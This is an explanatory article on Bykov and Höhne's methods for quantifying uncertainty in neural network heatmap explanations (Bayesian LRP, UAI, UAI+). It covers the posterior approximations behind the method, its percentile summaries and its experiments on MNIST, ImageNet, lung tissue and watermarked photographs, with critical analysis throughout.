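# Marina Höhne on quantifying uncertainty in neural network explanations

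## Why should an explanation of a neural network come with a measure of uncertainty?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) develops ways to interpret the predictions of machine learning systems that are too complex to read directly, especially deep neural networks. The usual explanation of a single prediction, such as the label a network gives to a photograph, is a heatmap that colours each pixel by how much it counted for or against the label. Kirill Bykov, Marina Höhne and colleagues argued in *How Much Can I Trust You?* (June 2020) that one heatmap is not enough. They proposed explaining many plausible versions of the same network and showing the user where the heatmaps agree. Bykov and Höhne are joint first authors of that paper and of its successor, *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), whose journal version came out in September 2025.

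Höhne studied technomathematics in Aachen and Berlin, worked for a time on controlling prostheses, and earned a doctorate on explainable AI at the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin) in 2017. She founded the Understandable Machine Intelligence Lab there in 2020 with a two-million-euro grant from the German research ministry. Since November 2022, she has headed a data science department at the Leibniz Institute for Agricultural Engineering and Bioeconomy (ATB) in Potsdam and held a chair at the University of Potsdam, according to ATB's *Boost for Data Science in the Bioeconomy*.

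Höhne's own reason for the work is that "we need to know how the model behaves before we use it", as she said in *Intelligent machines also need control* (2021), a profile by the Berlin research institute BIFOLD. Her examples were medicine and autonomous driving. She said existing methods can identify whether a dog's nose or ear influenced a classification, but no single method yet gives a complete understanding of how a model behaves.

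### Heatmaps and the LRP rule

An attribution method takes a trained network and one input, and assigns each feature of the input a number called its relevance, which is positive if the feature counted for the prediction and negative if it counted against it. The features of a photograph are its pixels, so their relevances form an image, called a heatmap or saliency map. Bykov and Höhne colour positive relevance red and negative relevance blue, after dividing the positive values by the largest one and the negative values by the size of the most negative one. The colours therefore rank the pixels only within one image, and the same red in two heatmaps can stand for different amounts of relevance.

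Some attribution methods treat the network as a closed box and only watch how its output responds to changes in the input. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method Bykov and Höhne mostly use, works from the inside. It starts with the output score for a class and passes that score back through the layers. At each neuron it shares out whatever relevance has arrived there among the neuron's inputs, in proportion to what each input contributed. The basic version, LRP-0, has the rule

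$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of input $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight on its connection to neuron $j$, and $R_j$ is the relevance that has reached neuron $j$ from the layers above.

If a neuron has inputs 1 and 2 and weights 3 and −0.5, the contributions are 3 and −1, so its output is 2. If the relevance to be shared out is also 2, LRP gives the first input 3/2 × 2 = 3 and the second −1/2 × 2 = −1. These shares add up to the original 2, and LRP aims to keep this total constant from layer to layer. Bykov and colleagues compare this principle to the conservation of current in an electrical circuit. On a heatmap, the first input would be red and the second blue.

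Now suppose the same neuron has the weights 1 and 0.5. Each input contributes 1 and receives a relevance of 1. The output is still 2, but the second input has turned from blue to red. More data of the same kind may not show which pair of weights is right. If the second input is twice the first in every training example, both pairs always give the same output on the training data.

### Networks with a distribution of weights

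Ordinary training ends with one value for each weight. It searches for the setting that makes the training data most probable, usually with some preference among settings built in beforehand, and forgets the rest. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over settings. The literature is not unanimous about the term. The tutorial *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) gives as the common core a network with random components that someone has trained by Bayesian inference, and in Bykov and Höhne's work the random components are the weights. Bayes' theorem supplies the distribution after training, the posterior:

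$$p(W \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid W)\,p(W)}{\int p(D \mid W)\,p(W)\,dW}.$$

A weight setting $W$ has a high posterior probability if it fits the training data $D$ well and was plausible before anyone saw the data. The integral in the denominator runs over every possible setting, and nobody can compute it for a neural network, so researchers sample networks from an approximation of the posterior. An ordinary network is the extreme case in which one setting has all the probability.

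People had used Bayesian neural networks mainly to measure uncertainty about the prediction itself. The 2021 preprint gives the example of a microscope slide from a cancer patient, divided into patches. An ordinary network gives each patch a score for "cancer", which looks like a probability after rescaling but is not one. A Bayesian network also measures how much the score varies across plausible weights, so a pathologist can see which patches have unstable scores. Neither network shows which cells within a patch influenced its score.

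### The argument

The 2020 paper bases its argument on the posterior distribution over a network's weights, since a finite training set leaves many weight settings plausible. For each setting, an attribution method such as LRP produces one heatmap of a given image, because relevance is a fixed function of the image and the weights. A spread of plausible weights therefore produces a spread of heatmaps. Users normally see the heatmap from only one setting, and they cannot tell from it whether other plausible settings would produce similar ones. Bykov and Höhne conclude that blind belief in such a heatmap can lead to "excessive unwarranted trust in explanations".

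There is little to dispute in the argument before its last step. If one accepts a posterior over weights, a distribution of heatmaps follows mathematically, and only its width for real networks is an open empirical question. The last step is about people, and the 2020 experiments included none, so they did not compare how far users trust a heatmap with and without its uncertainty. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) raises the same worry that an explanation of a highly uncertain model may give users false confidence in doubtful predictions. It also names the opposite danger, that uncertainty about whether explanations are valid can erode trust. Both dangers are reasons to measure the uncertainty.

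A hospital running a classifier runs one network, with one setting of the weights, and LRP gives one heatmap for that network. A user who wants to know only what the network did does not need to consider other settings that would have fitted the data equally well, because they do not change what this one computed. But a user may also want to know whether the tissue in red is evidence that the training data support, or whether it is red through an accident of training. The spread of heatmaps across settings is relevant to this second question. The 2020 paper does not separate the two questions and describes the distribution simply as a way to assess the reliability of standard LRP.

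In the paper's leading example, VGG16, a widely used image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, labels a picture "castle". Standard LRP gives positive relevance, shown in red, to the castle but also to a gas lamppost and a car. Bykov and Höhne sampled many versions of the network and took the 5th percentile of the relevances at each pixel, a cautious summary. The castle stayed red and the lamppost turned blue.

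The paper presents this heatmap as an improvement that keeps only the parts about which the classifier is most certain. But a pixel stays red only if about 95 of 100 sampled networks give it positive relevance, so six exceptions are enough to turn it blue. The lamppost may still have counted as evidence for "castle" in most of those networks, and in the original VGG16 too. If the network had learned to associate old lampposts with castles, a red lamppost would correctly show how it reached its label, even if a human viewer thought the reasoning was poor. The new heatmap does show that relevance is consistent across the plausible networks for the castle but varies for the lamppost, which a user could not have learned from the standard heatmap.

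### From "why" to "how much"

The paper's title echoes Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's very influential *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The features with the largest coefficients are the explanation. In one test, Ribeiro and colleagues declared a random quarter of the features untrustworthy. Simulated users then gave each prediction a yes-or-no verdict, rejecting it if the linear model's output changed when they discounted the untrustworthy features in the explanation.

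Bykov and Höhne write that the field had discussed at length why one should trust a model, and that they would ask how much one can trust it. Their method lets the user choose how cautious the explanation is. A cautious heatmap shows only what nearly all the sampled networks agree on, and a more permissive one also shows what a few of them pick out.

Höhne and her colleagues think the right choice depends on the application, because the harm done by marking something irrelevant or missing something relevant varies from one application to another. The 2020 paper suggests that the cautious heatmap may suit the more critical domains, and offers pathology as a first example. A year later, Höhne distinguished between two medical tasks in remarks to BIFOLD. She said explanations with high certainty could speed up diagnosis by pointing to the tissue most likely to be cancerous. For screening, she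 recommended explanations that include the uncertain regions, since the aim there is to overlook nothing. Both tasks are critical and concern cancer, so the level of caution can't be set by the stakes alone and depends on which error would be worse for the user.

The 2020 paper gives no rule for choosing the level and leaves matching explanations to a "desired risk profile" for later work. According to its broader impact statement, a poor explanation would have no direct consequences as long as people use it only to support decisions. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's premise. A doctor who trusts a misleading heatmap too much is using it to support a decision, and the argument about unwarranted trust is about this very case.

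### Was it the first?

According to the abstract of the 2020 paper, no methods for quantifying the uncertainty of explanations existed at the time. The claim in the introduction is only that, as far as the authors knew, no earlier work on explaining neural networks had quantified it. Work from 2019 contradicts both claims.

LIME is a counterexample to the broad claim. Because LIME draws its altered copies at random, two runs on the same input can give different explanations. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) measured this variation by running LIME 100 times on one input and counting how often each feature ranked among the most important. In one experiment, they built artificial data in which a decision tree sorts the examples into six groups, each with a different set of three features that matter. For some groups, LIME mostly picked the features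 the tree used for sorting instead of those that mattered within the group. When they made LIME sample ten times closer to the input in one such group, it recovered the right features. On real text, a classifier with 92% test accuracy had stable and sensible explanations for one document and uninformative ones for another. All of their models were random forests, boosted trees or naive Bayes classifiers, so this case does not contradict the narrower claim.

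Schwab and Karlen's *CXPlain* (NeurIPS 2019) explains a model by training a second one to estimate how much the first model's error grows when each feature is masked. To measure uncertainty, they train several of these explanation models on different random resamples of the training data. The median of the estimates becomes the feature's importance, and a low and a high quantile bound its confidence interval. They tested the method on neural networks and reported that the uncertainty estimates correlated strongly with the accuracy of the importances on new data. But the network being explained stays fixed, so the intervals measure uncertainty about how well the second model has learned its task. They could be very narrow even if the first network were one of many that fit the data equally well and use different evidence.

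The closest forerunner comes from medical imaging. In *Uncertainty and interpretability in convolutional neural networks for semantic segmentation*, Wickstrøm, Kampffmeyer and Jenssen (2020) trained networks to outline polyps in colonoscopy images and asked how confident one can be that the features a heatmap highlights mattered to the network. Their paper was online in November 2019, about seven months before Bykov and Höhne's preprint. Their technique, Monte Carlo Guided Backpropagation, switches off random neurons at test time, so each run samples different weights from an approximate posterior. For each run, they compute how sensitive the output is to each pixel, setting negative signals to zero during the backward pass. They then take each pixel's standard deviation across runs, which gives a heatmap that reflects uncertainty about the weights.

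The 2020 paper cites none of these three works, although they were not obscure. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020), which came out two months after the preprint, cites both CXPlain and the LIME study.

Bykov and Höhne added generality and a more informative summary. Wickstrøm and colleagues had combined one attribution method with one approximation of the posterior. The 2020 framework accepts any attribution method and any approximation from which one can draw sample networks, and it reports percentiles instead of a standard deviation. The castle picture depends on the percentiles, because a standard deviation measures how much a pixel's attribution varies across the sampled networks without showing whether the pixel is evidence for the label in some and against it in others. The 2025 journal version makes roughly the same claim. Its abstract no longer describes the work as the first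 of its kind, and its account of earlier research presents the contribution as the method's generality and its ways of summarising many heatmaps. It still does not discuss the three precursors of 2019.

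## How does the method turn one heatmap into a distribution of heatmaps?

Bykov and colleagues called their 2020 method Bayesian LRP, or B-LRP, because it applies LRP to networks sampled from the posterior. For an input $x$ and training data $D$, it works as follows:

1. Draw a setting of the weights, $W_m$, from the posterior $p(W \mid D)$.
2. Compute the heatmap $R_m = R(x; W_m)$.
3. Repeat until there are $M$ heatmaps.
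4. At each pixel, sort the $M$ relevances and take the one at the chosen percentile $\alpha$.

As a formula,

$$\text{B-LRP}_\alpha(x) = \mathcal{P}_\alpha\big(\{R_1, \dots, R_M\}\big), \qquad R_m = R(x; W_m), \quad W_m \sim p(W \mid D),$$

where $\mathcal{P}_\alpha$ takes the percentile of each pixel separately. With 100 heatmaps and $\alpha = 5$, the value at a pixel is roughly its fifth-lowest relevance.

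The $M$ heatmaps are samples from the explanation distribution,

$$p(R \mid x, D) = \int \delta\big(R - R(x; W)\big)\, p(W \mid D)\, dW.$$

The delta function $\delta$ puts all the probability on the single heatmap that LRP computes for $W$, so all the randomness comes from the weights. In the successor paper, Bykov and colleagues replace the delta function in the integral with the heatmap itself. Strictly, that gives the average heatmap, not a distribution, but they sample in the same way.

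Computing time grows in proportion to $M$, since every sampled network needs its own heatmap. The journal version adds a smaller amount of time for sorting the values at each pixel. Bykov and Höhne found that 100 samples were enough for stable results at coarse percentiles such as the 5th, and warned in 2020 that the 1st percentile and below would need more.

### Where the sampled networks come from

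Step 1 relies on an approximation of the posterior, and the successor paper uses three: MC dropout, the Laplace approximation and deep ensembles.

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of neurons at each step, which helps to prevent overfitting. People normally stop doing this once training is over. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015), Gal and Ghahramani showed that leaving it on amounts to sampling from an approximate posterior. If $A$ is the matrix of trained weights in a layer, each run uses

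$$W = A \cdot \mathrm{diag}(z_1, \dots, z_K),$$

where each $z_j$ is 1 with a fixed probability and 0 otherwise. A zero removes a whole column of weights, which has the same effect as switching off one neuron in the layer below. Gal and Ghahramani proved that ordinary dropout training, with a penalty on large weights, already fits this random matrix to the posterior of a related probabilistic model, a deep Gaussian process. A network trained with dropout therefore needs no further training. For B-LRP, the same neurons have to stay off while LRP passes the relevance back, so that each heatmap belongs to one network.

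The proof assumes dropout before every layer of weights. The small network that Bykov and colleagues trained on handwritten digits in 2020 has dropout in only two places, so the filters in its first layer are the same in every sample.

The Laplace approximation also works on networks trained without dropout. Ordinary training aims for weights $\hat W$ at a peak of the posterior. The slope at a peak is zero, so a second-order expansion of the log posterior leaves only a constant and the curvature:

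$$\log p(W \mid D) \approx \log p(\hat W \mid D) - \tfrac{1}{2}(W - \hat W)^\top H\, (W - \hat W).$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $-\log p(W \mid D)$ at $\hat W$. Exponentiating the right-hand side gives a Gaussian with mean $\hat W$ and covariance $H^{-1}$. If a small change in a weight would badly worsen the fit, the curvature is high and the samples of that weight stay close to its trained value. Samples of a weight that the data barely constrain vary widely.

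This requires only a trained network and the data to measure the curvature, hence the term "post-hoc" in *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (2024). Open-source libraries such as *laplax* (2025) now automate the calculation. According to *Laplace Redux* (2021), the Laplace approximation performs about as well as other approximations of the posterior, typically with much less computation.

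$H$ has a row and a column for every weight, so it is too large to store for most networks. Bykov and colleagues used a common shortcut, Kronecker-factored curvature, which handles each layer separately and builds its curvature from two much smaller matrices. The method also needs two regularisation constants, one additive and one multiplicative, and they set both to 0.1. These constants change the covariance, so the width of the explanation distribution depends partly on the values the user chooses.

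Even networks sampled around one trained network can have different explanations for the same label. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (Chen, Yu and Muttaqi, 2026) applies the same idea to a network that classifies disturbances in voltage signals. Instead of LRP, it uses occlusion, which blanks out a short stretch of the signal at a time and records how far the class score falls. Three networks from the Laplace posterior had comparable accuracy, and all correctly labelled one signal as a sag (a brief drop in voltage) combined with flicker (a repeated fluctuation). Their explanations differed on whether the sag, the flicker or both had produced the label.

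A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same architecture, trained separately from different random starts. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) treats the ensemble itself as an approximate posterior. In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020), Wilson and Izmailov argue that ensembles can come closer to a true Bayesian average than some methods called "Bayesian", because separate training runs end in different regions of good weights. Dropout and Laplace, by contrast, derive all their samples from a single trained network.

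An ensemble takes a lot of training. For one experiment, Bykov and colleagues trained 100 networks for 20 epochs each (an epoch is one pass through the training data), or 2,000 epochs in total. They trained the single networks behind the dropout and Laplace samples for 100 epochs each. The owner of a network already in use can apply Laplace without retraining, and MC dropout too if the network has dropout layers, but an ensemble requires training more networks. Training time doesn't measure how well any of the three matches the true posterior.

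### Two pixels with the same average

Suppose two pixels both have a mean relevance of 0.5 across the sampled networks, so an average heatmap would show them in the same red. The relevance of each follows a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for the first pixel and 0.5 for the second. The 5th percentile of a normal distribution lies 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, which is 0.5 − 0.16 = 0.34 for the first pixel and 0.5 − 0.82 = −0.32 for the second. A heatmap of 5th percentiles would therefore show the first pixel in red and the second in blue.

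About 84% of the networks still give the second pixel positive relevance. It is blue because the other 16% exceed this percentile's 5% cutoff. If relevance is normally distributed across the networks, a pixel with positive mean relevance turns blue once its standard deviation exceeds about 61% of its mean.

At the 95th percentile, the first pixel has a value of 0.66 and the second 1.32, so the less certain pixel is now more prominent. A single percentile also can't separate how strong a pixel's relevance is from how consistent it is across networks. A pixel with a relevance of exactly 0.34 in every network would look the same at the 5th percentile as the first pixel. A user has to compare at least two percentiles to see how wide the spread is.

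### Limits of percentiles taken pixel by pixel

The limits in this part follow from the arithmetic of percentiles and are analysis, not findings of Bykov and Höhne.

A percentile map may not match the heatmap of any sampled network. The neuron in the earlier LRP example had two possible pairs of weights. One gave its two inputs relevances of 3 and −1, and the other gave them 1 and 1. If the pairs are equally probable, the 5th percentile is the lower value at each input, which is 1 for the first and −1 for the second. Neither pair of weights produces that heatmap. It also breaks LRP's conservation rule, because its relevances add up to 0 while the neuron's output is 2 with either pair.

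For the same reason, a red region at the 5th percentile doesn't show that 95% of the networks' heatmaps mark the whole region as relevant. A different 5% may leave out each pixel, so in a region of 20 pixels, every heatmap could leave out at least one. The bands that Chen and colleagues draw between low and high percentiles have the same limit, because they describe each point of the signal separately. One network's explanation can leave the band at some point even if most of its values lie inside.

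The 5th percentile is also cautious only about positive relevance, since negative relevance in a few networks is enough to turn a pixel blue. Pixels that consistently count against a label are still blue at the 95th percentile. Pixels that are blue at the 5th percentile and red at the 95th have negative relevance in some networks and positive relevance in others.

Bykov and colleagues overlooked this in 2020 when they described a tissue sample that a network had classified as cancer. They wrote that at the 5th percentile the network had captured both the cancerous areas, in red, and the non-cancerous areas, in blue, with high certainty, but that at the 95th the blue areas shrank and turned red. The certainty therefore applied to the red areas, and to no more of the blue than the part that stayed blue.

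With 100 samples, the percentiles are themselves only estimates. The number of sampled networks that fall below the true 5th percentile at a pixel follows a binomial distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation

$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 2.2.$$

Within two standard deviations, the estimate may fall anywhere from about the 1st to the 9th percentile. This error doesn't change the colours of the two pixels above. But a pixel with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3 has a true 5th percentile just above zero, and its estimate could plausibly fall anywhere between −0.20 and 0.10, so the pixel might be red in one run and blue in the next. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

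The warning about the 1st percentile is well founded, because there is a 37% chance that none of 100 networks falls below the true 1st percentile at a given pixel.

### Intersection, union and UAI+

In the successor paper, Bykov and colleagues call the 5th-percentile map the intersection explanation and the 95th-percentile map the union explanation, and refer to the two together as UAI. The formula is the same as for B-LRP, with any attribution method in place of LRP. The names are approximate. A strict intersection would include only what all the networks have in common, so it would take the minimum at each pixel, and a strict union would take the maximum. A single unusual network could then determine a pixel's colour. Using percentiles avoids this by ignoring the few most extreme values.

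They also introduced a third summary, UAI+, which covers positive relevance only. In both the preprint and the journal version, they define it as the probability that a pixel's relevance is "less than some small predefined value" $\varepsilon$. Under that definition, a pixel that no network uses would get the highest score. But their figures show high scores in red and the captions describe red as high importance, so the inequality in the text appears to be the wrong way round. The quantity that fits the figures is the share of networks in which the relevance exceeds $\varepsilon$:

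$$\text{UAI}^+_i(x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big[R^*_{m,i} > \varepsilon\big].$$

Here $i$ is the pixel, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. $R^*$ is the relevance divided by the largest value in any of the $M$ heatmaps. Bykov and Höhne set $\varepsilon$ to 0.05 because positive relevance below that level is hard to see in a heatmap. All the heatmaps share one scale, so an extreme relevance from a single network can push moderate relevances from the others below the threshold.

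UAI+ counts networks, so it is easier to interpret than a percentile. Applying the threshold of 0.05 to the two example pixels without rescaling gives the first a score of almost 100% and the second about 82%. The published figures colour UAI+ in bands of 20 percentage points, which would put both pixels in the top band. The intersection map would show the second pixel in blue.

### Clusters of heatmaps

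Percentiles and UAI+ treat each pixel separately, so they lose the information about which pixels are relevant together. Clustering keeps this information because it groups whole heatmaps. Bykov and Höhne clustered many heatmaps of the same image with SpRAy (Spectral Relevance Analysis), which Lapuschkin and colleagues had developed to find recurring patterns in the heatmaps of many images.

The procedure first normalises the heatmaps and shrinks them by averaging neighbouring pixels. It then links each heatmap to the ones most similar to it. If the heatmaps fell into completely separate groups, a matrix computed from these links would have one eigenvalue of zero for each group. In practice the groups overlap a little, so the user counts the eigenvalues near zero that come before a jump and takes that count as the number of clusters. The k-means algorithm then assigns each heatmap to a cluster.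 The average heatmap of each cluster shows its pattern, and the cluster's share of the samples shows how common that pattern is.

Bykov and colleagues tried this on a picture of trousers from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. They sampled heatmaps from one network by MC dropout and found seven clusters, whose average heatmaps highlight different parts of the picture. In the preprint, they interpreted the clusters as the network's main strategies for making the prediction. In the main text of the journal version, they no longer assume that clusters correspond to separate peaks of the posterior, and call the clustering exploratory.

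The later reading is safer. K-means divides any set of heatmaps into as many groups as the user requests, even if the heatmaps vary smoothly. The number seven also depends on how far the user shrinks the heatmaps and how many neighbours each one has. All the samples came from one trained network with different neurons switched off, so the clusters can't show what a separately trained network would have learned.

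### What the average heatmap explains

Averaging is the simplest summary, and the successor paper proves that for some attribution methods the average has an exact meaning. Let $f_W(x)$ be the class score from a network with weights $W$, and let $T_x[f]$ be the heatmap that an attribution method gives for a function $f$ at the input $x$. The method is linear if the heatmap of a weighted sum of functions is the same weighted sum of their heatmaps:

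$$T_x[a f + b g] = a\,T_x[f] + b\,T_x[g].$$

The mean over the posterior is a weighted sum over networks, or strictly an integral. For a linear method, it therefore makes no difference whether one averages before or after computing heatmaps:

$$T_x\big[\mathbb{E}_W[f_W]\big](x) = \mathbb{E}_W\big[T_x[f_W](x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_W\big[R(x; W)\big].$$

The left-hand side is the heatmap of the mean prediction, and the right-hand side is the mean heatmap.

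Bykov and colleagues show that this holds for three methods. The gradient method uses the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel, and the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. In a network of ReLU neurons, which output zero for a negative total input and otherwise pass the total on unchanged, LRP-0 multiplies each input by its gradient. The input is the same for every sampled network, so this is linear too. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one and multiplies by the difference between them, which also preserves sums. The theorem holds "almost everywhere" because the only exceptions are the rare inputs at which a ReLU neuron is exactly at its switching point and has no derivative.

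The neuron from the LRP example illustrates the theorem. Its inputs are 1 and 2, and its two possible heatmaps, (3, −1) and (1, 1), average to (2, 0). Averaging the two predictions gives a function with weights 2 and 0, whose heatmap is also (2, 0). The theorem is about the average of the predictions. Averaging the weights gives the same function for a single active neuron, but generally not for a deep network.

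The theorem saves a lot of memory because a computer can compute a heatmap for each sampled network one at a time and average the heatmaps. Explaining the mean prediction directly would require holding all the networks and their intermediate calculations in memory at once.

The theorem does not cover LRP-CMP, the mixture of LRP rules used to make the castle heatmap. With LRP-0, it applies to the mean class score, not to the Bayesian network's predicted probability, which is calculated by converting the scores into probabilities with a nonlinear function and then averaging them.

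The proof does not apply to percentiles because they are not linear. The networks with the lowest relevance at one pixel may have the highest at another, so the 5th percentile of a sum generally differs from the sum of the 5th percentiles. In the neuron example, the relevances add up to 2 in both networks, so the 5th percentile of their sum is 2, but the separate 5th percentiles, 1 and −1, add up to 0. So while the mean heatmap is the heatmap of the mean prediction, an intersection map is not the heatmap of a cautious prediction.

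## What did the experiments find?

In 2020, Bykov and colleagues checked whether the pixels their heatmaps rank highest are the ones the network depends on most. The cautious 5th-percentile heatmaps did better than standard LRP. In the successor paper, they checked how well the heatmaps locate an object whose position is known. On cancer tissue, the cautious heatmaps did worse than ordinary ones.

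### Deleting the most relevant pixels

The 2020 test is called pixel-flipping. It ranks the pixels of an image from most to least relevant, replaces them with random values in that order, and records the network's score for the true class after each replacement:

$$s_k = f\big(x_{\{i_1, \dots, i_k\}}\big).$$

Here $i_1, \dots, i_k$ are the $k$ most relevant pixels, and the subscript on $x$ means that these pixels have lost their original values. If the heatmap is right about which pixels matter, the score falls steeply. Samek, Binder and colleagues had developed the test for colour images in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), and used it to show that LRP explained classifications better than two older methods.

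Bykov and colleagues first tested the method on 1,000 test images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using a small network that was 99.1% accurate. The 5th and 25th percentile heatmaps identified the most relevant pixels more accurately than standard LRP. The 5th percentile heatmap kept this advantage for roughly the first 12% of pixels removed, or about 120 of the 1,024 pixels in each image. Standard LRP was better at finding moderately relevant pixels. The median heatmap behaved much like standard LRP.

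They then used VGG16 on 300 ImageNet photographs from ten classes, including castles, lemons and teapots, with 100 sampled networks per photograph. The 5th percentile again found the most relevant pixels more accurately. The paper describes this as quantitative confirmation of the castle picture, but the castle heatmaps came from LRP-CMP, while the pixel-flipping scores came from a simpler LRP rule, LRP-ε.

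Bykov and Höhne take the MNIST result to mean that standard LRP is noisy enough for less relevant pixels to outrank the most relevant ones by chance. Noise is probably not the whole explanation, because the median also combines many sampled heatmaps and should remove much of the same noise, yet it did no better than standard LRP. Unlike the median, the low percentiles rank a pixel with consistent relevance above one with the same average relevance and a wider spread. The result therefore suggests that removing the pixels that are consistently relevant across the sampled networks hurts the prediction most.

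The size of the advantage is hard to judge because the paper shows the results only as curves, without a table. Such curves are commonly summarised by the area under them, which *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) uses as a score, with smaller areas being better. On MNIST, the cautious heatmaps do better on the first pixels and worse on later ones, so the area could favour either method. Integrated gradients showed a similar pattern in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), where its curve fell by far the most steeply at first but then levelled off.

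Pixel-flipping also has weaknesses. An image full of random pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the image looks strange rather than because evidence is missing. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that both effects contribute. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) showed in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that the shape of the removed region can reveal information. For example, if the deleted pixels trace the outline of a 7, the image still shows a 7. The paper also noted that different versions of the test rank attribution methods differently.

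### One lung-cancer slide

The 2020 paper's medical example is a single image of lung tissue, which a VGG19 network correctly classified as cancer. The network had a weighted F1 score of 0.9047 on its test set. F1 combines precision, the share of the network's "cancer" labels that are right, with recall, the share of cancer images it finds. The data came from *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* (2019), for which Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues cut 13,165 patches from the slides of 39 lung cancer cases. They reached a similar F1 of 0.90 with another network.

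The red areas stayed almost the same from the 5th percentile to the 95th, so nearly all the sampled networks used them as evidence of cancer. The blue areas at the 5th percentile lack similar agreement among the networks, although the paper treats them as equally certain.

The paper reports no measurement of whether the red areas contained the cancer. Hägele and colleagues had already shown how to make one. A pathologist on their team labelled 2,722 individual cells in lung tissue, and they scored their heatmaps by how well the relevance picked out the cancer cells. Bykov and Höhne called their own example a first showcase and left more detailed analysis for later.

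### The watermark on the horse photographs

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's body language. Researchers use the name for a model that gets the right answer for the wrong reason. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a case in Pascal VOC 2007, a standard set of photographs. About a fifth of its horse pictures have a tag in the corner naming their source, and one classifier had learned to rely on the tag. When the researchers cut the tag out of horse pictures, the classifier's evidence for "horse" weakened considerably. When they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the label changed from "car" to "horse".

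That classifier was an older type of model. Lapuschkin and colleagues also tested a deep network on the same pictures. Its heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, and cutting out the watermark hardly affected its decision. Bykov and Höhne trained a VGG16 on the same dataset and found that the watermark was still red at the 5th percentile. They present this as confirming the earlier result, but it is a new finding about their own network.

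A watermark that stays red at the 5th percentile has positive relevance in about 95% of the sampled networks. The red is therefore unlikely to result from one particular setting of the weights, which a single LRP heatmap can't rule out. But all the samples were dropout versions of one trained network, so the result doesn't show that a second network trained on the same photographs would also use the watermark.

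A high UAI+ score for the watermark also does not show that the label "horse" depends on it. Bykov and colleagues did not repeat the cutting and pasting of the watermark, which would have tested this directly. In one of the horse pictures in the 2021 preprint, UAI+ gives high scores to both the rider and the watermark, so the network had other evidence for "horse" and might have kept the label without the watermark.

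The journal version adds a second case, in which a standard VGG16 trained on ImageNet consistently gives positive relevance to Chinese-language watermarks when it labels pictures "carton" or "monitor". *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), which used a different explanation technique, also found that a VGG16 uses such watermarks to recognise cartons.

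### Digits on random backgrounds

For their main quantitative test, Bykov and colleagues no longer used pixel-flipping and instead compared heatmaps with known object locations. They explain in the journal version that tests based on altering the input are not straightforward to apply to a distribution of explanations, because they were designed for models with a single explanation per prediction. Yet in 2020 they had applied pixel-flipping to percentile heatmaps, each of which gives a single ranking of the pixels.

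Location tests assume that a network bases its label on the object. If the network relies on a watermark instead, a correct heatmap would score badly. To reduce this risk, Bykov and Höhne used MNIST digits pasted onto randomly chosen photographs from CIFAR, a collection of small colour images. The background is unrelated to the label, so learning from it would not help the network predict the label.

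The experiments used two scores. The first, AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a random pixel on the digit has a higher relevance than a random pixel off it, with ties counting half. An AUC of 1 means every digit pixel outranks every background pixel, and random relevances would give 0.5.

The second score, relevance mass accuracy, comes from Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. It is the share of the positive relevance that falls on the object:

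$$\text{MA} = \frac{\sum_{i \in O} R_i}{\sum_{j \in I} R_j}.$$

$O$ is the set of pixels on the object, and $I$ is the set of all pixels. Both sums exclude negative relevances. A heatmap with a single red pixel has a mass accuracy of 1 if that pixel is on the digit.

The test used 10,000 images, with 100 sampled heatmaps for each. The baseline is the heatmap of an ordinary network that uses the average weights. A deep ensemble has no such network, so it has no baseline. The journal version gives these averages:

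| Heatmap | Ensemble AUC | Ensemble MA | Laplace AUC | Laplace MA | Dropout AUC | Dropout MA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Baseline | – | – | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| Intersection (5th percentile) | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Union (95th percentile) | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
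| UAI+ | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.94 |

With the ensemble, nearly all the positive relevance left in the intersection heatmap is on the digit. The union heatmap covers the digit much better, but 23% of its positive relevance is on the background. Bykov and Höhne conclude that the union shows more of what the networks have learned about the object, and that a pixel with positive relevance in the intersection very probably belongs to the object.

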